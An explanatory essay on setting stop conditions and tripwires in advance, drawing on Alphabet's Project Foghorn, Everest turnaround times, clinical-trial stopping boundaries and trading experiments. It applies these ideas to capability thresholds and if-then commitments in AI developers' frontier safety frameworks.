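# Stop conditions and tripwires set in advance, in projects and in AI development

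## What is a stop condition, and what must it specify?

A stop condition is a threshold that people set before they know how an undertaking will turn out, together with a commitment to stop if the threshold is crossed or not reached. Mountaineers use stop conditions to decide when to turn back, traders to limit losses, and companies to end unpromising research projects. Several AI developers have published policies that would require them to hold back a new model with a dangerous ability until they had adequate safeguards. A stop condition must be written carefully if it is to bind anyone when the time comes to stop, as a project to make fuel from seawater illustrates.

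### One project, six parts

X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, ran Project Foghorn from 2014 to 2016. According to X's *Quitting = optimism?* (2021), the team used an electrochemical process to make seawater more acidic, which releases carbon dioxide. The gas can then react with hydrogen to form a liquid that could replace petrol.

In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, Kathy Hannun (2016) describes how the team she led set a stop condition for a project whose chemistry worked but whose price was uncertain. When work began, a fuel selling at $8 for the equivalent of a gallon of gasoline could have competed in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Marketing, distribution, profit and the like would take up $3 of that, leaving $5 for production. The team decided to walk away if the production cost did not come down to $5 per gallon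 equivalent within five years.

A complete stop condition has six parts, and Foghorn's had at least five of them.

| Part | Question it settles | Foghorn |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What does the team measure? | Production cost per gallon equivalent, from a cost model |
| Threshold | Which value decides? | $5 |
| Date or frequency | By when must the value hold, or how often does someone check it? | Within five years |
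| Required response | What must follow? | Walk away as soon as possible |
| Decider | Who judges that the condition has come true? | The project lead, who made the final call |
| Override and amendment | Who may set the result aside, or change the rule? | Hannun mentions no such rule |

Business Standard's *Alphabet's 'moonshot factory' promises the moon* reports that Foghorn ended at a staff meeting in January, after two years of work, and that everyone on the team received a bonus. By then, the cost estimates for extracting carbon dioxide and making hydrogen had convinced Hannun that $5 within five years was out of reach. She was comparing a forecast with the threshold, so the stop condition could only be as reliable as the cost model behind the forecast. Half of the team's effort went into that model. An engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries made sure that it included maintenance,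 labour, taxes and overhead, which the others might have overlooked.

### States and dates

X calls such limits "kill metrics" or "kill criteria". Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, popularized the second term in her book *Quit* (2022). In The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #840*, she says that the best kill criteria combine a state and a date. Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives Duke's formula: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit."

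One of Duke's examples is a new humanities PhD who wants a tenure-track post. Duke advises looking up how long it usually takes to get one, marking that date on the calendar, and doing something else if the search hasn't succeeded by then. Without the date, each postdoctoral fellowship or temporary teaching job feels like progress, even though it may not bring a permanent post any closer.

The simplest case is the turnaround time on Mount Everest. Climbers leave the highest camp around midnight under a rule that anyone who hasn't reached the summit by a set hour, 1 pm in Annie Duke's account, must turn back, even if the summit is only a hundred feet away. In Lux Capital's *Why quitters are heroes with “Quit” author Annie Duke*, she explains that anyone who reaches the top later runs too high a risk of descending the Southeast Ridge in the dark, and the ridge is narrow, with a fatal drop on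 either side. The state is "on the summit", the date is 1 pm, and the response is to descend. The climber may feel well and have plenty of oxygen at 1 pm, because the danger of descending in the dark is still hours away.

On 10 May 1996 three clients of the guide Rob Hall, like Hannun, applied the rule on the basis of a forecast, before the deadline had passed. Stuart Hutchison, John Taske and Lou Kasischke were moving slowly in a queue of climbers when, according to Duke, Hall said that the summit was three hours away. It was about 11.30 am. They worked out that they would get there too late, turned round, and were back in camp by about 2 pm, according to the timeline in Mission-Centered Solutions' *Case Study* (2010), which follows *Into Thin Air* by their fellow climber Jon Krakauer.

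Duke's formula covers the first four of the six parts. Its "state" includes the indicator and the threshold, and it also specifies the date and the response. It leaves out who decides and who may change the rule, which hardly matters when a person is making a promise to herself. In an organisation, however, those two parts can determine whether the other four have any effect.

### When a part is missing

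The indicator should track the part of the project that might fail. Otherwise, a team can pass its own test without solving the real problem. If Foghorn's team had tracked the chemistry instead of the cost, it would have had good news to report throughout. Drake retells an analogy from Astro Teller, the head of X, in which someone hopes to earn money from a monkey that juggles torches on a pedestal. That person should train the monkey first, because the pedestal can certainly be built.

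The threshold needs a single value, or people can't tell whether they have crossed it. On Everest in 1996 it seems not to have had one. Jo Bennett writes in the *New Zealand Herald* that Hall drilled his clients on a turnaround time of 1 pm, while Dave Roos, writing for History.com, gives 2 pm. LitCharts' study guide to Krakauer's *Into Thin Air* offers an explanation, which is that Hall had suggested both times and committed himself to neither. According to the timeline from Mission-Centered Solutions, Krakauer and the guide Andy Harris reached the top between 1.12 and about 1.25 pm. Hall arrived at about 2.15 with another guide, Mike Groom, and a client, Yasuko Namba. Another client, Doug Hansen, was still on his way up at 4. All six were late under a 1 pm rule, but Krakauer and Harris were in time under a 2 pm rule.

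A stop condition needs a date, because without one a team can always say that it hasn't met the criteria yet. X's H2E project, which tried to draw drinking water from the air with solar heat, had exact criteria. X's *Shifting sands and “moonshot compost”* (2022) lists a cost of $0.01 per litre, a price within reach of people living on under $10 a day, and the ability to work at high temperatures, but no date. X closed the project because proving that the device could meet the criteria would have taken a great deal more development. That may well have been right, but X still had to decide at the time how much more work was too much, which it could have decided in advance by setting a date. Where events might cross a limit at any moment, the condition must instead specify how often to measure, because people can't act on the limit unless someone checks whether it has been crossed.

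A threshold with no required response only triggers a review. Wharton Executive Education's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals*, a short management guide that draws on Duke's book, describes both reviews and stop conditions. A review takes place at a set interval and asks whether the goal is still worth pursuing. A stop condition, or kill criterion, might be to continue developing a product "unless I fail to hit these benchmarks within the next two months". People at a review decide whether to stop based on what they know and feel that day, whereas people with a stop condition have made that decision in advance and only need to check whether the condition has been met. Actual kill criteria often fall somewhere between the two. Hannun's criteria, which she calls "signals", narrowed her decision but still left some room for judgment. She describes the team looking at numbers close to the limit and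 asking whether a breakthrough might be just around the corner.

A stop condition must also specify who decides. On Everest, Hall was best placed to enforce the turnaround, but he was himself on the way to the summit after 2 pm and, by Duke's account, badly wanted Hansen to get there. When Hansen came into view at 4, Hall went down to help him finish the climb. Both men died, and Schaffer (2026), in *'I wish I'd never gone'*, puts the toll of that night's storm at eight. Duke advises giving the decision to an outsider, a "quitting coach" with no stake in carrying on. X's management has at times shared the decision with the people running the project. Eugénie Rives (2022), in *Moonshot Compost*, recalls deciding with X's leaders to close her robotics project a few weeks before its first deployment to customers.

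Foghorn's gap was in the sixth part. Its $5 limit assumed a pump price of $8, and pump prices change. Fortune (2016) attributes the end of the project to a fall in the price of oil, after which the fuel no longer made business sense. If petrol gets cheaper, a team could reach $5 and still have a fuel that won't sell, and if petrol gets more expensive, $5 is too strict. So there are legitimate reasons to change a threshold, and *'Goals Should Come With a Warning'* (Russell) reports that Duke herself tells people to re-evaluate their kill criteria and set new ones. But if nobody has settled beforehand who may do this and on what grounds, the person who most wants to continue can do it when the decision is due. An amendment changes the rule, while an override leaves it in place but lets the work continue anyway. An escape clause is an exception written into the rule from the start, for instance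 that the rule lapses if competitors do not stop either.

### Tripwires, kill criteria and targets

People often use these terms loosely. In Top Traders Unplugged's *Pro Poker Player Annie Duke on When to Quit*, Duke counts both turnaround times and stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell an investment once its price falls to a set level) as kill criteria. More distinct definitions are helpful. A *tripwire*, the broadest term, is an observation, named in advance, that forces a change of plan, also named in advance, such as calling in an inspector or adding a safeguard. A *stop condition* is a tripwire whose response is to halt. A *kill criterion* is a stop condition for a project, and usually takes Duke's form of a state and a date.

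An *outcome target* is a result that an organisation aims to reach, with no fixed consequence for continuing if it falls short. Alongside its kill metric, Foghorn had a target of bringing sea fuel to market within five to ten years at a price that could compete with petrol. Both concerned cost, but they differed in what the team had to do if it fell short. You can't tell from a figure alone whether it is a target or a kill metric. H2E's $0.01 per litre, for example, was a cost target that X also listed among its kill criteria. Duke complains that goals set a finish line but include no instruction for quitting before it. She tells of Siobhan O'Keeffe, who broke her leg around mile 8 of the 2019 London Marathon and ran on to the end. Researchers use the term *escalation of commitment* for people's wider tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put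 in.

Stop conditions also differ in whether they require progress or limit danger. Foghorn's threshold was a level of progress that the project had to reach in time. Duke's rule that she leaves the poker table once she has lost $2,000 is a danger limit. The difference matters when evidence is lacking. A team that must show progress by a date stops if it has nothing to show, but under a danger limit work continues until somebody shows that the limit has been crossed, so poor measurement favours carrying on. The turnaround time is meant to avoid a danger but takes the form of required progress, so a climber who is unsure whether the descent will be safe only has to check the time.

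### The version for AI

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which the policy requires more safeguards or a halt. The threshold is part of an *if-then commitment*, in which the developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing.

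Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It concerns a model whose advice could give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In the terms above, the capability is a tripwire, and it becomes a stop condition only if the safeguards are not ready.

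It is a danger limit, with the usual weakness of danger limits, and its indicator is much harder to measure than a cost per gallon. The direct test would be to let novices try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so most tests use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and a model that does badly on them may do better with different prompts or more tools. Early frameworks also did not always specify the response. As the Carnegie Endowment primer described it in 2024, Google DeepMind's framework named critical levels of capability and a range of possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards went with which level.

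## Where should the threshold be set?

Foghorn's team could derive its $5 limit from the price of petrol, but a danger limit has no such starting point. Whoever sets one must weigh the harm of stopping unnecessarily against the harm of failing to stop, and then allow for slow tests, slow responses and misleading readings.

### Two ways to be wrong

An organisation makes a *false stop* if it halts when continuing was safe or worthwhile, and a *missed stop* if it continues when it needed to halt. Let F be the cost of a false stop, M the cost of a missed stop, and p the probability, on the evidence so far, that the danger is real. Halting is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Continuing is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is p × M. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

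p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false stop does 20 units of harm and a missed stop does 180. The threshold is then a 20/200, or 10%, chance that a stop is needed. At 10%, halting and continuing each have an expected harm of 18. At 15%, the expected harm is 17 from halting and 27 from continuing. An organisation that follows this rule will often halt unnecessarily. Of ten halts at the 10% level, about nine will be false stops, but together they do 180 units of harm, the same as the one disaster that the tenth halt prevents.

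The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a missed stop to the loss from a false stop. If the missed stop loses 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1%. The threshold rises if the false stop is the larger loss. For example, a team on a cheap research project with a large possible payoff might lose 180 by giving up wrongly and 20 by carrying on in vain. It should quit only when it is at least 90% sure that the project will fail.

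The rule assumes that a halt costs nothing if the danger is real. If safeguards cost the same whether or not the danger is real, the comparison is between F and p × M, and the threshold in the example becomes 20/180, about 11%. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applies a similar test: safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. He looks for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of damage above $10 billion. This pairing fits the rule, since safeguards that cost $1 billion and removed the risk entirely would break even at a probability of 1% for $100 billion in damage and 10% for $10 billion.

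Putting a figure on M is much harder than the arithmetic. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) looked at how regulators in other industries set their limits and found that most seem to have copied them from elsewhere. Yet the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

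Some of that spread reflects different attitudes to large disasters. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills 100 people must be a hundred times less likely than one that kills 10. If M rose in proportion to the number of deaths, the cost rule would require it to be only about ten times less likely. Under the Dutch limit, then, a large accident counts as worse than the same number of deaths spread over small ones. Koessler and colleagues likewise recommend a "margin of safety" that grows with how serious and irreversible the harm would be.

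### Leaving time to respond

If a danger is growing, an organisation that waits until it reaches the limit will act too late, because it checks only now and then and needs time to respond. The threshold has to sit below the danger level by as much as the indicator can grow in the meantime. For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate:

threshold = danger level / 2^((testing interval + response time) / doubling time)

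Suppose an AI capability becomes dangerous at 16 units and doubles every 4 months. The developer tests for it every 2 months and needs 6 months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the threshold on the day of a test. The developer won't notice the crossing for 2 months, and its safeguards will be ready 6 months after that. The capability doubles twice in those 8 months, so the threshold must be 16/2^(8/4), or 4 units.

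Changing one assumption at a time shows what the threshold depends on.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| As above | 4 |
| The developer tests every month | 4.8 |
| Safeguards take 2 months instead of 6 | 8 |
| The capability doubles every 3 months | 2.5 |
| Tests reveal only half of the true capability | 2 |

In this example, developers gain a lot by preparing the safeguards earlier and little by testing twice as often. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to do most of the preparation before the final training run. They can model the risks, set the thresholds and predict which safeguards will be needed while still planning the model. That leaves only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen risks for later.

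The last two rows are reasons for a *safety buffer*, a further reduction in the threshold to cover errors in the estimates. A developer that set the threshold at 4 and then saw the capability double every 3 months would have a model at about 25 units by the time its safeguards were ready. Capabilities can also jump when a developer finishes a new model, which a smooth growth curve leaves out.

The developer can set the threshold for halting higher than 4, because stopping takes much less time than building safeguards. If the developer can halt at once, the threshold only has to allow for the 2 months between tests, which puts it at 16/2^(2/4), or about 11.3. The developer could therefore set a tripwire at 4 to start building safeguards and a stop condition at 11.3 to halt if the safeguards are not ready. If the work goes to plan, the safeguards will be ready in time and the developer will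 not have to halt.

### Testing more than once

Frequent testing catches a danger sooner, but it also makes a false alarm by chance more likely. Medical statisticians have studied this problem because doctors who compare two treatments want to stop the trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. That figure applies to a single test at the end of the trial.

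Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when investigators repeatedly test accumulating results at the 5% level and the treatments are in fact equally good. The chance is 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as more tests are added. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but each test in a trial reuses the data from earlier tests. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had analysed their results along the way. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

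The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians measure the evidence by *z*, the observed difference divided by its standard error, and an ordinary 5% test requires a *z* of 1.96. Pocock's boundary raises this requirement by the same amount at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the required *z* under their method as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the critical values, with equivalent significance levels in brackets, are:

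| Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but requires a stricter final test. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it very hard to stop early, when a few patients can swing the result, and leaves the final test close to the usual standard. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, call it perhaps the most intuitive of the common boundaries for that reason.

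The choice of boundary can decide a trial's result. Pocock tried his boundary on a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. At the fifth look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one combination and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a *z* of 2.06. The difference would have been significant in an ordinary test, but it fell short of Pocock's boundary, and he judged it interesting but inconclusive. O'Brien and Fleming's final limit is 2.04, so under their boundary the same data would narrowly have shown that one combination was better. Anyone free to choose the boundary after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion. Investigators therefore need to fix it before the trial begins, although *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* allows them to move the looks later if they have already fixed how to divide the permitted error over time.

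The correction doesn't have to make a test much larger. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* covers the same problem in A/B tests, which companies use to compare two versions of a product. Without correction, the false alarm rate rose above 8% with two looks at the data and to about 11% with four. O'Brien-Fleming boundaries kept the rate near 5%, and with one interim look they raised the maximum sample size from 500 to between 502 and 519.

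A trial can still stop early under strict boundaries. A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients planned to follow 690 people. Ciolino and colleagues report that it stopped enrolling after results from 174 patients gave a *p*-value of 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125. By then 221 patients had joined, and an analysis of all of them found a benefit of almost the same size.

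Trials also have an equivalent of the kill criterion, a *futility boundary*, which is used to end a study that is unlikely to find anything. SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, used one that grew stricter over time. At the first look, the investigators would have considered stopping only if there was almost no difference between the groups, with a *p*-value of at least 0.949. By the fourth look, 0.293 was enough. The trial stopped at that look, after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, with good outcomes in 20.5% of the intensive group and 21.6% of the standard group. A project team could likewise require little progress early on and more as the deadline approaches.

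A futility limit can also be a probability. Investigators typically consider stopping when the chance of a positive final result drops below 10–20%. Under the cost rule, they are acting as if abandoning a useful treatment were four to nine times as bad as completing a useless trial.

### Who has to prove what

A trial can require different amounts of evidence for different conclusions. The protocol *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* describes a trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir, with looks at the data planned after 25%, 50% and 75% of the trial. Evidence of harm had to reach a *z* of about 2.37 at each look, while evidence of benefit had to reach 4.33 at the first, 2.96 at the second and 2.36 at the third. The investigators accepted weaker evidence of harm because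 they weren't trying to prove definitively that the drugs were harmful.

Danger limits involve a similar choice. The usual rule is "halt if danger is shown". Under the alternative, "halt unless danger is ruled out", work stops until somebody produces the evidence to continue. The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. If "shown" means at least 90% likely and "ruled out" means less than 10% likely, then at a 30% probability of danger, work would continue under the first rule and stop under the second.

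Under the cost rule, waiting for 90% makes sense only if a false stop is nine times as bad as a missed stop. If a missed stop is nine times as bad, as in the example with 20 and 180, the people who want to continue should have to bring the probability below 10%.

They can do that only if the test is good enough. Suppose experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 80% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%, and the developer may continue. If it detects only 40%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 13%, and the developer still has to stop. Under a "halt if danger is shown" rule, a clean result from either test would let the work continue, so a developer would have little reason to pay for the better one.

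Repeated testing also has different effects under the two rules. If danger must be ruled out, the main concern is a false pass. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each test, a developer that may run five independent tests and keep the best result has a 23% chance of getting a pass. Trial statisticians correct for repeated attempts to show a benefit, and a developer would need to make the same correction for repeated attempts to show safety.

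The stricter rule also has a drawback. It may be impossible to rule out a danger, and a temporary halt would then become permanent. F would be the loss of everything useful the model could have done, rather than a few months' delay, and under the cost rule, that larger F would mean a higher threshold.

### What to measure

A threshold can be set on a *leading indicator*, which changes before harm occurs, or a *lagging indicator*, which changes only once harm has begun. The earliest indicator for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it, which a developer can forecast before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations may pose systemic risk, and a US executive order required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26. But a model trained with that much computation may be harmless, so Koessler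 and colleagues recommend using computation only to decide which models need a closer look.

Tests of what a model can do come later but are more informative about the danger. They have also become harder to design. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) describes an attempt by METR, the nonprofit where he is policy director, to write AI research tasks that would occupy a human expert for eight hours. The models already did about as well as the experts had done after two hours. He suggests that some tripwires might have to depend instead on how much AI companies use a model in their own research, or on reports of incidents.

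Both of those are lagging indicators, and a lag adds to the lead time. In the earlier example, an indicator that trails the capability by 4 months would lower the threshold from 4 to 2. Lagging indicators are still useful for harms that start small, but the first incident with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Karnofsky gives AI-assisted fraud as an example of a harm that starts small, since early cases might prompt banks to improve their detection before losses became too serious.

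Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which limit the probability and severity of the harm itself. For instance, a developer might accept only a certain increase in the chance that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

In principle, a risk threshold is better than a capability threshold because it directly concerns the harm people want to prevent. It also lets a developer measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, whereas separate capability thresholds might be strict for one and lax for the other. But nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Past incidents are few, so estimates rely on risk models and expert opinion, and a company with a product to release has an incentive to prefer low estimates.

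They therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to work out a capability threshold, and basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold. A *risk model*, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, connects the two. Suppose a developer will accept an added 0.1% chance per year of a successful biological attack, and expects two people a year to attempt one with its model's help. That help may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the capability threshold is the test score at which experts expect the model to give that much help. If the developer adds safeguards that defeat nine attempts in ten, it can allow a model that gives ten times as much help.

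Campos and colleagues call the test score a *key risk indicator* and the safeguards' success rate a *key control indicator*. Once a developer has set the risk it will tolerate and the value of one indicator, that determines the value of the other. The researchers suggest surveying experts to find, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points.

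The two papers disagree about how binding a risk limit should be. Campos and colleagues want developers to commit to it, and to pause development if they can't reach the required level of control. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision alone, and would treat them as one consideration among several. Their caution seems justified when a finished model is awaiting release, because the developer can easily skew an estimate toward the answer it wants. It is a weaker reason for keeping the limit loose earlier, when the developer is setting the capability threshold and doesn't yet know which answer would suit it.

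Anyone setting a risk threshold must also say which risks it includes. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If a company could divide its risks into smaller categories without lowering the limit for each, it could take on more risk while meeting every threshold. The baseline also matters, because if a developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what rivals' models already make possible, one company's reckless release can be used to justify another's.

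*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed published frameworks and found that most AI developers use capability thresholds. It recommends making any risk threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model.

### Which capabilities deserve a tripwire

By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all named capabilities that would require more safeguards, but they had given little explanation of how they chose those capabilities. Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing them.

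There should be a plausible account of how a model with the capability, if widely available without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards should be potentially difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt cheap and quick ones straight away without a tripwire. His examples are making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from well-equipped thieves. The possible damage should be very high even after society has had a chance to adapt, which excludes fraud. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and its description should be precise enough to guide the design of a decisive test.

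This produced six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping a novice make a known weapon, and helping a state develop advanced ones. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns much more cost-effective political or commercial persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. A model would meet the last if it could do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if AI progress became dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. The speed condition is a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would already be under way when anyone measured it.

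The case is stronger for some candidates than for others. A pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, as COVID-19 did, so even a small increase in the chance of one could justify expensive safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that the argument is probably weaker for cyberattacks. The best precedent there is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage. His damage estimates were rough and informal, and he calls the list a sketch. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

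The decisive test in his fifth criterion is a *limit eval*, his term for the hardest test of a capability that anyone could feasibly run. For biological weapons, an amateur guided only by the model might try to complete a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a real weapon. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked recent physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

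Limit evals are slow and expensive, but developers can design cheaper tests for the skills and knowledge a model would need to pass them. If a model fails one of these tests, such as answering basic questions about the relevant biology, that is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. If it passes, the developer has to move on to a harder test. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and put the costly safeguards in place.

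## Does deciding in advance help people stop?

A well-chosen threshold is useful only if people stop when they reach it. By then they may have put in years of work or a lot of money. Researchers have tested whether setting a rule beforehand helps people stop, in studies of students, senior executives and people trading with their own money. They found that writing a rule down helps much less than one might expect.

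### Why people carry on

Escalation of commitment to a failing course of action occurs in both small and large matters. Brockner (1992) suggests that the same mechanisms may explain why someone waits far too long for a bus when they could walk, and why the United States stayed in Vietnam.

In the best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a manager making investment decisions. Staw varied whether the students had made the original investment themselves and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students put the most new money into the original investment when they had chosen it themselves and it had failed.

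People who keep funding a failing project are usually said to be justifying their decision to start it. Stopping would mean admitting that the decision was a mistake, and if they put in more money they can still hope to be proved right. In a meta-analysis of research on escalation, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) count personal responsibility among the more common explanations. They also see some hallmarks of escalation in the US government's rescue of the insurer AIG, in which government support grew from $85 billion to $172 billion although government auditors were very unsure whether AIG could repay it.

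Staw's result is well known, but it has not replicated consistently. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies, lists two attempts to repeat it. Białek and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022.

People may also carry on when they have nothing to justify. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) explain how people can sincerely plan to stop and then fail to do so. Suppose a woman can bet $10 on a fair coin toss up to twice, and plans to stop if she loses the first toss and bet again if she wins. Her plan gives her a 1/4 chance of winning $20, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing $10. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so the chance of winning $20 may tempt her to start betting.

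If a gambler loses $10 on the first coin toss, she can accept the loss or bet again, with even odds of getting back to zero or ending up $20 down. For most people, each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. If losing $20 feels less than twice as bad as losing $10, betting again now looks better to her than stopping. She has learned nothing new about the coin, and she has no bad judgment to defend, since the toss was pure chance. If this account is right, anyone who relies on a plan to stop should expect to want to break it.

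### Limits that people can move

Heimer and colleagues used an online brokerage's records to compare traders' plans with their behaviour. The traders bet on price movements, mostly in currencies and mostly with borrowed money. The data cover 187,521 traders and more than 15 million positions between June 2013 and August 2015. Whenever traders opened a position, the brokerage made them set a loss limit and a gain limit, and its software closed the position if the price reached either one. Until then, traders could move the limits as often as they liked or close the position by hand.

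Most traders who changed the default setting planned to be strict about losses. Of all traders, 46% usually set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, accepting a small loss for the chance of a larger gain. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% kept the default, which put the two limits at equal distances from the purchase price.

Traders who were losing money on a position most often moved the loss limit further away, while those who were ahead most often sold before reaching their gain limit. They had planned for larger gains than losses, but reversed that plan while the position was open. With the effect of borrowed money included, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

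These were amendments in the sense used earlier, made by the person who most wanted to continue, just as the rule was about to apply. Some may have been justified, because a trader can learn something that makes the old limit wrong. But half of the positions lasted no more than 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for important news. It is still unclear from the records whether the limits were useless. Traders closed 46% of positions without revising anything, and they might have lost even more without limits, but the brokerage had no comparable customers trading without them to test this.

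Heimer and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants could learn nothing new about the bet as they played. They offered people recruited online up to 26 rounds of a 50-cent bet at even odds. One group of 99 decided round by round whether to go on. Another 99 first set binding limits on their total losses and gains. On average, they chose to stop after losing $4.06 or winning $7.88, and 85% of them set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. The people who decided as they went along did the reverse. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

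People could not ignore the binding limits, so this comparison shows what people wanted beforehand and what others did when free to choose. In another experiment, 149 people wrote down their limits before learning whether the limits would be binding. Among those who reached a limit and were free to ignore it, 80.7% kept betting.

People with non-binding limits were about as willing to start betting as those with binding ones. In the main experiment, the chance to set binding limits had made people 13 percentage points more likely to start. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". The finding suggests that a weak stop condition can do harm, because people may take a risk they would otherwise have refused if they expect to stop in time. The researchers worry about a European rule that requires brokers and wealth managers to tell clients when a portfolio has lost 10% of its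 value since the start of the quarter. They predict that most clients will ignore the warning or increase their bets, though they did not test this.

### When the sale happens by itself

*The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016) separated making a plan from carrying it out. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell investments that have gained value more readily than those that have lost value.

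Their 72 participants, students at the University of Konstanz, traded six imaginary assets over 30 rounds. In each round an asset rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising, between 40% and 60%, but participants didn't know which asset had which chance. The worst asset lost about 0.6% a round on average and the best gained about 1.6%. A falling price was therefore evidence of a bad asset, and an investor who cared only about average earnings should have put everything into the asset with the highest price. It usually made sense to sell a losing asset, whereas stopping made no difference to average earnings in the coin-toss game.

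One group traded by hand. A second group set a lower and an upper price limit for each asset, and the computer sold the asset when its price reached either limit. A third group also set limits, but the computer only notified them when the price reached one, and they decided whether to sell.

| What happened at the limit | Share of losses realised | Share of gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| No limits, trading by hand | 5.9% | 14.1% |
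| Reminder | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |

Each share is the number of units participants sold divided by the number they could have sold, with unsold units counted again in every round. Someone who held one losing unit for ten rounds and then sold it would have realised one loss in about ten opportunities. A low share therefore reflects delay as well as refusal to sell.

Participants with automatic sales realised losses at more than four times the rate of those who traded by hand. The reminder had no detectable effect, although people in that group had made the same kind of plan and were reminded of it at the right moment. This counts against the idea that people mainly need to think about their limits calmly in advance, or that they break their plans because they forget them.

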